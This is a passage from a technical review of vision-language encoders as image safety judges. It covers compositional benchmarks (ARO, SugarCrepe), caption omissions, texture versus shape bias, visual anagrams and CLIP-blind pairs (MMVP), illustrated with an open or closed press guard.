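Captioners also did very well on ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark that Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues introduced in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). The model sees one image and has to pick its true caption from a short list. In two of the benchmark's four parts, the list has two captions that differ in who does what ("the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse") or in which object has which property. In the other two parts, which use photographs from Flickr30k and MS-COCO, the list has the true caption and four versions of it with the words shuffled.

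Several models scored at or below chance on these tasks. They behaved as if a caption were a bag of words, a list in which the order doesn't matter. This is unsurprising because a contrastive training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can find the right match without using word order.

Tschannen and colleagues tested their own encoders on ARO, using the captioner's decoder to find the most probable caption. As a control, they also trained a decoder that never received an image.

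| Model | Attributes | Relations | Flickr order | COCO order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Contrastive, same data | 53.2 | 39.7 | 45.5 | 37.0 |
| Cap | 88.9 | 86.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Decoder without an image | 83.7 | 86.2 | 98.8 | 98.7 |

The control scored 98.8% on Flickr word order, 0.3 points less than Cap. A decoder trained on alt-text learns which sentences are likely in English, so it can reject "a white duck the its wings while in water spreads" without the image. It can reject a caption in which grass eats a horse for the same reason. The image helped much only on attributes, where it added about 5 points. ARO shows that contrastive models make little use of word order, but it is poor evidence that captioners extract more from images.

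Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, tried to remove the contribution of language. They divided the probability that a model gives to a caption with the image by the probability it gives to the same caption without the image, which they estimated by showing the model random noise. They applied this to BLIP, a model trained with both contrastive and captioning losses. On Flickr word order, BLIP's captioning score fell from 99.5% to 44.5%. Its contrastive score, which compares one vector for the image with one for the text, was 41.7%. The division may overcorrect, since it inflates the scores of rare texts and a shuffled caption is very rare. Even so, most of the captioning score's lead over the contrastive score on this task came from the model's knowledge of language.

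### Whether SugarCrepe repairs the flaw

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *SugarCrepe* to fix this problem. They had found that two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks. For SugarCrepe, they had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions, and people removed any that fit the picture. They then selected examples so that neither text-only model favoured the true captions overall. Each of the 7,512 remaining examples has one image, one true caption and one wrong caption that replaces something, swaps two things or adds something.

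The selection was designed to defeat the two text-only models, and they do score about 50%, which is chance. But the text still contains patterns that let other models beat chance. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a small captioner and tested it without images. It averaged 79.0% on SugarCrepe, while CLIP, which was given the images, averaged 72.9%. Even a model closely related to the grammar model used in the selection, but trained on a different language task, reached 68.5%.

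The next table compares this blind captioner's results with those of Tschannen and colleagues. The blind captioner was trained on a different dataset, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

| How the wrong caption differs | Contrastive | Cap | Captioner tested without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 94.1 | 91.1 | 58.5 |
| Attribute replaced | 84.6 | 88.3 | 70.8 |
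| Relation replaced | 67.1 | 85.2 | 75.6 |
| Objects swapped | 61.0 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| Attributes swapped | 65.5 | 88.7 | 77.6 |
| Object added | 86.4 | 98.6 | 97.5 |
| Attribute added | 77.5 | 99.3 | 99.1 |

SugarCrepe repairs ARO's flaw only in part, because the blind captioner can solve the "added" categories. Tschannen and colleagues regarded their captioners as having essentially solved those categories, and took the SugarCrepe results as strong evidence that captioning teaches things contrastive training can't. Language helps least with replaced objects, and in that category the contrastive model is ahead of Cap.

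Some of the captioners' advantage seems to come from the image. After Lin and colleagues' correction, BLIP's captioning score is still 85.5% on swaps, compared with 73.8% for its contrastive score. On replacements and additions, the two are within 3 points of each other. Both scores start from the same vision encoder, so the difference on swaps must come from how the model uses the encoder's output. The captioning score uses a decoder that attends to many patch tokens, while the contrastive score compares two single vectors. This is encouraging for generative judges, but it isn't evidence that a captioning objective produces a better encoder.

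Neither benchmark can establish how much visual detail an encoder captures, because both keep the image fixed and change the caption. An encoder could score highly and still produce the same vectors for images of an open and a closed guard. Testing for this requires pairs of images that differ in one detail.

### Better captions and captions tied to places

More recent work suggests that the choice between contrastive and captioning objectives matters less than the training text. *OpenVision 2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from an encoder trained with both losses and removed the contrastive one. The new version learns only by predicting detailed captions that another model wrote, without parallel prediction, and its decoder receives only about a third of the patch tokens at a time. For the large encoder, training time fell from 83 hours to 57 and results stayed about the same. In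 one multimodal system, accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, rose from 57.7% to 59.0%. The clearest decline was on questions about charts, where one configuration's score fell from 68.0% to 62.3%, though a larger encoder showed no such drop.

Changing the captions had a bigger effect. When Liu and colleagues trained the same design on machine-written captions instead of raw alt-text, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 56.9% on TextVQA and from 55.4% to 61.9% on GQA.

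Detailed captions may also favour captioning over contrastive training. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, switching from 12 million web captions to 10 million detailed ones raised the average accuracy of ordinary captioning from 77.4% to 80.6%, but lowered that of contrastive training from 78.5% to 74.8%. The two datasets contain different images, so the captions may not fully explain these changes. The results are consistent with Lavoie and colleagues' finding that contrastive models rely on a description's opening words, since a captioner has to predict the later sentences too.

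The most controlled comparison uses chest X-rays. In *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) trained the same encoder design from scratch on the same 100,000 studies with nine different objectives. Some objectives matched or predicted the radiologist's whole report. Others tied phrases from the report to the parts of the image they describe. Four combined one of each. The researchers then froze the encoders and trained a small network on each one for every task.

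Of the five training objectives used alone, the two regional ones were best at finding and locating abnormalities. On a scale of 0 to 100 for detection precision, contrastive training on regions scored 6.56 and regional captioning 5.64. Among the objectives that used whole reports, the sigmoid loss scored 5.02, captioning 3.82 and the standard contrastive loss 2.69. These scores are all too low for any of the encoders to be a usable detector in this setup. The standard contrastive loss on whole reports was the best of the five at classifying the image as a whole, but only by 1.8 points over the best regional objective, and combining it with a regional objective gave clearly better results.

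Captioning did better than contrastive training on most tasks, including writing new reports, when the encoders were trained on whole reports, but contrastive training did better on most tasks when they were trained on regions. For a small, local hazard such as an open guard, marking where the detail is in the training images may therefore help more than switching objectives. This takes a lot of work, because someone has to draw boxes and link them to phrases. The study also covers only one encoder design in one medical field, and the results might change if the encoders were trained further for each task.

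### What captions leave out

Captioning has the same limit as contrastive training. If nothing in a caption depends on whether the guard is open, information about the guard's position can't help the decoder predict any of the words, so the loss can reach its minimum without it.

How much this matters depends on what people leave out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theory that people in conversation say what is useful to their listener and skip what is obvious or irrelevant. Someone posting a photograph, for example, writes "at the game today!" rather than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". The researchers therefore predicted that captions would rarely mention where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what comes before or after.

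To check, they searched several datasets for keywords such as "right of", then read 100 matches of each kind to see how many described something visible in the image. The table shows the estimated percentage of texts that do. LAION is a collection of two billion web images with alt-text, and MS-COCO's captions come from paid annotators. GPT-4 wrote much of the training text for LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model.

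| Dataset | Position | Number | Absence | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MS-COCO | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The estimates are rough, and a keyword search will miss unusual phrasings. But the column on absence is worrying for safety judges, because many hazards involve something missing, such as a guard, a helmet or a railing.

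Omission can also make hazards easier to learn, because people skip what is normal and mention what is odd. That is why "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". If writers mentioned guards mostly when they were open, the 95% in the press example would be too high. With an even split between "open" and "closed", missing the guard's state would add 0.69 nats to the loss per mention instead of 0.20. The effect depends on writers noticing the guard and caring about it, which many may not do, since few people who post pictures of factories are safety inspectors.

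Models trained on LAION did badly on what its captions omit. Kamath and colleagues gave contrastive models an image and several captions to choose from. The models trained on LAION's English captions got 26% to 31% right when choosing among four positions for an object, and only 12% to 13% right on absence. Guessing gives 25% on both. Larger models and more data didn't help with position or with telling before from after, and helped only slightly with absence. They clearly improved only counting, which is the most common of the four in LAION.

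The vision encoder can't explain all of these scores. In the test of absence, the correct caption says that an object is "not" something, and the wrong ones deny properties that it does have. The models tended to ignore the "not" and choose a caption naming a property visible in the image, so they had detected the property but misread the text. Several commercial models from 2024 also scored far higher. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 98.5% on position, and OpenAI's o1 reached 64.7% on absence. Their training data is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether better captions explain the improvement.

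Machine-written captions, like those that helped OpenVision 2, don't solve the problem by themselves. The language models that write them learned from human text and picked up the same habits. The models also make mistakes. Many of the descriptions that Kamath and colleagues rejected in LLaVA-1.5's data were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right.

Captions include much more of this information when the instructions ask for it. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With MS-COCO's original instructions, 2% of the captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned what came before or after. With instructions that asked for all four kinds of information, the figures were 52% and 44%. So these things aren't especially hard to put into words. In a separate test, people who had to write more, but weren't told what to include,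 added more of what they already tended to mention and little of the rest.

A small training experiment points the same way. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the share that their instructions had produced. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The gain is modest, and it comes from training the whole system at a late stage, so it doesn't show how an encoder would do if trained on such captions from the start. Asking for one kind of information also did little for other kinds, so the captions would probably include guards only if someone asked about them.

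## Texture, shape and other local cues

Most captions name the main object in a picture, but an encoder can recognize that object by its shape or its texture. Either the outline or the fur of a cat is enough to match the word "cat". Texture bias is a tendency to classify by texture when texture and shape disagree. It could cause a judge to make mistakes when two pictures contain the same surfaces in different arrangements. Suppose the guard on the press is a yellow mesh panel that covers the opening in one photograph and is swung aside in the other. An encoder that registers yellow mesh near a press, but little about where the panel sits, represents both photographs in nearly the same way.

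### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. Their best-known example is a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They tested it on ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's class labels, without captions. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so it builds its description of an image step by step from small neighbourhoods of pixels. It gave the original cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat and the repainted one a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

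The full test has 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures in 16 everyday classes. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked one of 16 icons.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

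shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Here nₛ is the number of images for which the model answers with the shape's class, and nₜ is the number for which it answers with the texture's class. Researchers exclude the 80 images in which both cues come from the same class, leaving 1,200. If a model names the shape in 480 of these, the texture in 320 and something else in 400, its shape bias is 480/800, or 60%, because the 400 other answers aren't counted.

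People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, and few judges today would use one.

Their scores are probably low because texture is usually enough to classify ImageNet images. A network that can combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels still reached 70.0% top-five accuracy, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues restyled all of ImageNet to look like random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. On this version, the patch-limited network's accuracy fell to 10.0%, while a ResNet-50 trained on the restyled images reached 79.0%. This training also raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% without any change in architecture. The cues the network used therefore depended on how it was trained, as with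 Robinson and colleagues' encoders, which represented colour well at the expense of shape and texture under some training settings.

### What language supervision changes

Training with captions makes models rely more on shape, though still less than humans do. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) ran the cue-conflict test on models that combine a vision encoder with a language model. When the models picked one of the 16 classes from a list, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When they described the picture freely, most scored in nearly the same range, but one outlier scored 38.2%. A large CLIP encoder on its own, choosing the class name most similar to the image, scored about 60%.

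Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the models keep their encoder's bias only to some extent, but their direct comparisons suggest that most models do keep it. They compared eleven models with their own encoders and found differences in shape bias from −9.5 to +7.4 points. Only four of these differences were statistically significant, and the other seven were 3 points or less. Accuracy, meaning how often a model named either the shape or the texture, changed more. It was lower in every model than in its encoder, in one case by 24 points. Some of the evidence must therefore go unused after the encoder, even on a task as simple as naming an object.

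Wording can change which cue a model's answer follows. An automated search for prompts moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. The encoder produces the same vectors whatever the prompt, so for roughly a quarter of the images the model recognized, those vectors must have held both cues. This is good evidence that a single verdict can understate what the encoder has captured. Because the search used the test images, the range shows that such shifts are possible but doesn't estimate the effect of an ordinary prompt. Asking for texture had more effect than asking for shape, which often did little more than a neutral question. Instructions have a limited effect on people too. Their shape bias fell only to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape.

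Prompt wording had less influence on another visual preference, the one between coarse structure and fine detail. Gavrikov and colleagues blended the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another and counted how often a model named the picture that supplied the coarse structure. InternVL-Chat 1.1 named it in 34.5% of its correct answers, and the most effective prompts only lowered this to 32.9% or raised it to 38.6%. Telling a judge to consider the overall layout may therefore have little effect.

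The shift towards shape happens gradually. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested checkpoints of one CLIP-type model from before training to epoch 65. Texture bias was strong early and then declined, and image noise reduced accuracy less as training went on. *Evolution of CLIP representations* reports the same shift in CLIP models of several sizes, all of which still relied on texture more than people do.

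As the texture bias declined, so did the model's agreement with people about image distortion, which had peaked early in training. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured this agreement by comparing how far apart the model placed an original picture and a distorted copy with how bad people thought the distortion was. An encoder chosen for its final accuracy at naming objects may therefore be worse than an earlier version at registering blur or compression damage, which would matter for a judge that grades image quality. The evidence that one decline causes the other is weak, since any two quantities that both fall during training will correlate. Fine-tuning a judge on human ratings might also restore the lost sensitivity.

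CLIP models are also trained on far more images than ImageNet networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the move towards shape comes from language. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of language. Classifiers trained on class labels with added guidance from language relied much less on texture in a cue-conflict test.

### Taking one cue away

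In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether the cue-conflict test measures texture bias. They have three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues ran it. First, the "texture" pictures also contain colour and pieces of outline. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so there is more of it to detect. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

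They also object to the question, because a model may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without needing it in ordinary pictures. So they removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shapes of the object's parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written class names.

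The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept, in percent.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Shapes of parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer, class labels | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
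| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell far more when the parts of an image were broken up than when its texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues therefore argue that the model depends mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. Better training removed much of this dependence without a change in architecture. Overall, CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

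The texture column is weaker evidence than it looks. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail in place, so a network that kept 80% of its accuracy may still have been using texture. They acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between tiles.

The first column is ambiguous for a different reason. CLIP kept 95.9% of its accuracy when the tiles were shuffled, but so would a model that ignored arrangement altogether. Suppression can show what a model needs to name an object, but not whether it would detect that the parts had moved, as a judge has to do with the guard.

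The cues a model needs also depend on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 separately on different kinds of images, it relied most on the shapes of parts for everyday photographs, on colour for many medical images and on texture for aerial and satellite images. Texture bias is useful for aerial and satellite images because a field planted with one crop appears as a texture.

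### The dispute over the measure

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, defends the original claim. Kayyam accepts that background texture distorts the test by Geirhos and colleagues, but objects that suppressing a cue leaves traces of it. The paper's experiment uses much simpler pictures, 28 pixels wide, in which every square has a striped surface and every circle a dotted one, so either cue is enough to learn the task. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 of these pictures and tested them with the surfaces swapped, with texture alone and with shape alone.

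The networks were nearly perfect when the cues agreed. When the cues conflicted, their predictions followed texture. The suppression test also showed a reliance on texture, with higher accuracy from texture alone than from shape alone. In its abstract, *Position* attributes the contrary findings to researchers mistaking sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. Because an ear is also a local cue, this explanation fits Burgert and colleagues' results better than their title does.

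Kayyam argues that the bias comes from convolution itself and that more data won't remove it, but the experiment doesn't support this well. Texture alone also beat shape alone in a small transformer and in a plain network with no convolution, so something else about the task must favour texture. The reason may be that stripes and dots cover more pixels than an outline does. Training on repainted images also raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. Kayyam responds that this training changes behaviour but leaves the mechanism intact, so the bias can return when the pictures change. The experiment also used tiny networks trained without captions, so it can't show how a large encoder trained on captions behaves.

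A third team, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), thinks the score is at fault. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, they point out that a ratio doesn't show how often a model recognizes either cue. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, as does one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score can also rise without any gain in shape recognition. In the earlier example of 480 shape answers and 320 texture answers, 200 fewer texture answers would raise the shape bias from 60% to 80%.

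Many of the cue-conflict images are also hard to read. When Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the textures and shapes, agreement was only 0.29 for textures, compared with 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This weakens Gavrikov and colleagues' conclusion that the language model discards one of the two cues. They based it on finding that three models put almost all their confidence in one cue, and that in one of these models the shape and the texture were the top two answers only 17.7% of the time. In some of those images, the other cue may have been unrecognizable.

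Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images that present shape and texture separately, using classes where one of them is distinctive, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. They score each cue as 1 divided by the right class's position in the model's full ranking, so second place earns 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. They average these scores separately for shape and texture, and report both averages as well as the ratio.

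On this test ResNet-50 had almost no preference between shape and texture, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Three CLIP-type encoders preferred shape. Encoders with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to score higher on both cues, so there is little reason to expect a good encoder to ignore texture.

Developers often store a network's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of several ResNets, the old test showed a growing preference for shape, but the separate averages in their own test showed that sensitivity to both cues was falling. However, because the new test never makes the two cues conflict, it can't be used to predict which one a model will follow when they disagree.

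### The same pieces in a different order

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) designed a test that comes closer to the problem with the guard. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, they used an image generator to make 16 square tiles that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a model can't tell them apart by texture or by the shapes of parts within a tile. The score is pair accuracy, meaning a model gets credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly. Guessing among the nine classes would score about 1%.

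Scores varied widely among 86 models, even among those that did about equally well on ordinary pictures. A SigLIP encoder with 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet scored 77.8%, while a transformer of the same type trained on class labels, with 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 23.6%. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Networks confined to small patches scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the others probably did not succeed by inspecting the seams between tiles.

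DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, was also among the best, so captions aren't necessary for a high score. Shape bias predicted the anagram scores poorly, accounting for only about 41% of their variation. Training on repainted images, which had greatly raised shape bias, barely improved the scores. That supports Kim and colleagues' criticism of the ratio.

To find where DINOv2 processes arrangement, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer at a time. The score collapsed when patches in the middle layers could attend only to others within one or two patches, but hardly changed when they could attend only to more distant ones. In a strong CLIP-type model, pictures made of the same tiles had similar vectors in the early layers, but by the final layers similarity depended on the object's class, not on shared tiles.

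Large encoders of the kind that most judges use can clearly represent the arrangement of parts. But the rearrangement in an anagram also changes the object's class, such as from wolf to elephant, and captions name those classes. Opening the guard on a press changes the arrangement without changing the class. An encoder whose final vectors depend mostly on the object's class may therefore do very well on anagrams and still give photographs of the press with its guard open and closed nearly the same vector.

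### When the picture is damaged

Noise, blur or distortion can also damage an image's shape and texture cues separately. In *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026) sort such damage by which of the two it affects, and argue that each type leads to a different kind of mistake. A model shown a damaged picture of a dog might answer "bear" if the texture still fits, or "wolf" if the shape does.

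Their remedy requires no training. The model processes the damaged picture along with two altered versions, one that keeps only edges and one with its pieces shuffled. The method then uses the model's answers for the altered versions to correct its answer for the damaged one. On pictures with two kinds of damage at once, this raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 45.5% to 57.3% (*Supplementary Material*). The encoder and the language model were unchanged, so the damaged pictures' vectors contained more usable evidence than the original answers reflected.

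The results are weaker evidence on whether shape and texture are the right categories. An older method that uses a single noisy copy reached 54.3% on the same pictures, so separating shape from texture added at most 3 points. The three models that Qiu and colleagues tested are also several years old.

Local texture may also lead a model to report objects that aren't there. *SDCD* (2026) attributes part of this problem to encoders that treat an image as a bag of patches, ignoring their arrangement. Its method shuffles the patches and penalizes any word the model still predicts with confidence, on the reasoning that such a word can't depend on the object's structure. This reduced invented objects on several benchmarks. A judge that relies on texture this way might accept a patch of yellow mesh as proof that the press has a working guard.

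### Shapes visible only from a distance

Some pictures contain a word or object that appears only when the viewer steps back or squints. Li, Cai and Wang (2025) made 112 of them for *SemVink*, split evenly between words and objects, by using an image generator to hide each one in an ordinary scene such as a city street. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found between 0% and 5.4% of the hidden content when asked directly. Naming the right answer in the question raised this to 10.7% at best. Telling the models to zoom out or adjust the contrast didn't help, and neither did worked examples.

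When Li and colleagues shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models found between 91% and 100% of the hidden content. The researchers attribute the improvement to reduced redundancy. The full-size images produced about 1,000 near-identical vectors, compared with about 10 for the smaller ones. The repeated background detail may have drawn attention away from the larger pattern.

The count of repeated vectors is weak evidence, because for many encoders a smaller picture simply produces fewer vectors. LLaVA-1.5 is more informative because its encoder always takes a square of 336 pixels, so a shrunken picture must be enlarged again, which effectively blurs it. Its score on hidden words still rose from 0% to 91%, so removing fine detail was apparently enough for this model. *SMSP* (2026), which tested hidden characters, similarly concludes that fine detail in the background diverts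 the model's attention. Presenting the picture at several scales improved every model tested.

Shrinking the image is a less reliable remedy than the first results suggested. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (October 2026) reports that current GPT, Gemini and Claude models still answer that there is no text in some pictures where people can read it, even when the pictures are shrunk. Across the unmodified models it tested, shrinking recovered only part of the hidden text. The models' internal representations encoded the coarse pattern strongly but the identity of the letters only weakly. The letters became much easier to extract when the researchers supplied the right regions of the image. The models therefore fail partly to represent the text and partly to use what they do represent. Training them to read such text helped, but somewhat weakened other visual abilities.

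Shrinking the picture also destroys small details. At 128 pixels, the 100-pixel gap left by the open guard would shrink to less than 4 pixels. A judge that has to catch both hidden words and open guards would need the picture at more than one size, and a rule for when the verdicts differ.

### What carries over to a judge

Results from classifiers apply most directly to judges that score similarity, because a CLIP classifier and a CLIP filter do the same calculation. A filter that compares the elephant-skin cat with the text "a cat" uses the same similarities that produced CLIP's shape bias of about 60%. Relying on texture may do little harm in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree, but the two conflict more often in generated images. A hand with flawless skin and six fingers has the right texture and the wrong structure, so a score that depends heavily on texture would be too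 high.

The well-known shape-bias score of 22% for ResNet-50 should not be applied to generative judges, because that model has a different architecture and was trained on different data with a different objective. The figures from Gavrikov and colleagues are a better starting point, but they come from 2023 and 2024 models that chose among 16 kinds of object. Judging safety requires more than naming an object, so a judge's error rate on safety verdicts cannot be inferred from its shape-bias score.

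Wording can bring out a neglected cue, and this finding should carry over because it depends on how these models combine an encoder with a language model. A policy writer could ask whether the mesh panel covers the opening instead of whether the press is safe. This would help only if the patch tokens encode the panel's position, and the benefit may be small, since shape prompts had only a small effect.

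Opening a guard rearranges an object's parts without changing the object's name. Burgert and colleagues also rearrange parts by shuffling image tiles, but they test whether a model can still name the object, not whether it registers the change. Testing whether an encoder registers an open guard requires comparing the vectors it produces for pairs of pictures that differ only in the guard.

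## Images that CLIP encodes alike, and what its patch tokens still hold

CLIP's training does little to make it distinguish between two photographs that would have the same caption. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looked for such photographs by searching large image collections for pairs that look different but have nearly the same CLIP vector, which it called CLIP-blind pairs. Its results became the best-known evidence that multimodal models inherit blind spots from their vision encoders. A later experiment with the same encoder found that much of the detail missing from these vectors was still in the patch tokens.

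### How the search works

The search compares how CLIP and DINOv2, the encoder trained on images alone, encode pictures from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images. A pair counts as CLIP-blind if the cosine similarity of its two vectors (their dot product after both are scaled to length 1) is above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The low DINOv2 similarity suggests that the pictures look different. If CLIP gives them almost the same vector, it must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously.

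The search shows that two pictures' vectors differ only slightly, but CLIP could still tell the pictures apart if the text's vector happened to point along that difference. Two vectors of length 1 with similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, which is 0.32 when c is 0.95, so the pair's scores for the same text could differ by up to 0.32. A much smaller difference would be enough, because at the limit Radford and colleagues set on CLIP's temperature during training, a lead of 0.02 makes one caption about seven times as probable as another.

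### The MMVP benchmark

Tong and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand and wrote questions about the details CLIP had missed, such as whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. Their benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. According to *ESC* (2026), both images in a pair come with the same question and options but have different correct answers, so a model that answers from its language prior alone scores zero.

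Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. They missed 4.3% of the questions, so they failed at most 8.6% of the pairs and got both images right in at least 91.4%. GPT-4V, the best of the models tested in 2023, got both images right in 38.7% of the pairs. Apart from GPT-4V and Gemini, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

To rule out a problem with language, Tong and colleagues swapped the order of the two options, which changed GPT-4V's score from 38.7% to 40.3%. Replacing the letters (a) and (b) with numbers gave 37.3%. They concluded that the weakness lies in the vision encoder, not the language model. The results make a preference for the first option, or for one letter, an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the encoder is at fault, because a language model that fails to use what the encoder supplies would also score about the same in either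 order.

### Nine patterns, and what scale changed

Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 what the questions had in common, and it proposed nine visual patterns. To test whether bigger or better-trained CLIP models handle these patterns, they built a second set, MMVP-VLM, with 15 pairs for each. In this set, the model gets two images and two short descriptions and has to match both correctly.

The table compares those results with more recent ones from *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven generative models, most of them from 2025, on the original 150 pairs. All figures are pair accuracy in percent.

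| Pattern | Original CLIP | Best of ten CLIP-type models | Average of eleven generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation (which way a dog faces) | 13.3 | 26.7 | 56.7 |
| Presence of a specific feature | 13.3 | 26.7 | 80.3 |
| State (whether the ground is wet) | 20.0 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
| Count | 20.0 | 40.0 | 56.1 |
| Position relative to other things | 13.3 | 33.3 | 52.3 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
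| Physical structure | 20.0 | 46.7 | 69.1 |
| Text and symbols | 6.7 | 26.7 | 67.0 |
| Viewpoint of the camera | 13.3 | 53.3 | 58.0 |

The ten CLIP-type models range from 428 million to 5 billion parameters. Tong and colleagues concluded that scale helped with only two patterns, colour and state, and that every model failed on the other seven. The largest model averaged 33.3%, while a SigLIP model about a sixth of its size averaged 37.8%. Higher image resolution helped little or not at all. Sarridis and colleagues also found that model size is a poor predictor of whether an encoder avoids easy cues.

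The count of seven is less certain. With 15 pairs per pattern, one pair moves a score by 6.7 percentage points, and a result of 4 out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 11% to 52%. On colour, the original CLIP got 8 pairs right at its standard resolution and only 3 at a higher one. Viewpoint is among the seven "unsolved" patterns and colour isn't, even though the best score beat the original CLIP's by 6 pairs on viewpoint and by only 2 on colour. The table does support the conclusion that all these models were far from reliable on most of the patterns.

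Detecting an open press guard requires recognizing an object's state, while detecting a removed guard requires recognizing whether a feature is present. CLIP-type models do much better on state, with a best score of 73.3%, than on the presence of features, where the best score is 26.7%. But the test images show subjects such as butterflies and wet streets, so these scores give little idea of how well an encoder would do on presses.

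### Whether CLIP causes the later errors

Tong and colleagues argue that CLIP's weaknesses pass to the models that use it as their encoder. Their main evidence is the correlation between CLIP's accuracy and each generative model's accuracy across the nine patterns, which was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, two open models built on CLIP-type encoders.

With only nine points, the correlations are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% range is about 0.5 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and about 0.1 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP, before allowing for noise in CLIP's own scores. The comparison with closed models also doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Bard, a Google chatbot whose design was secret, had a correlation of 0.79, higher than InstructBLIP's, while GPT-4V's was 0.31. Tong and colleagues suggest that Bard shares CLIP's limitations, but it is also possible that some patterns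 are harder for any model, whatever its encoder.

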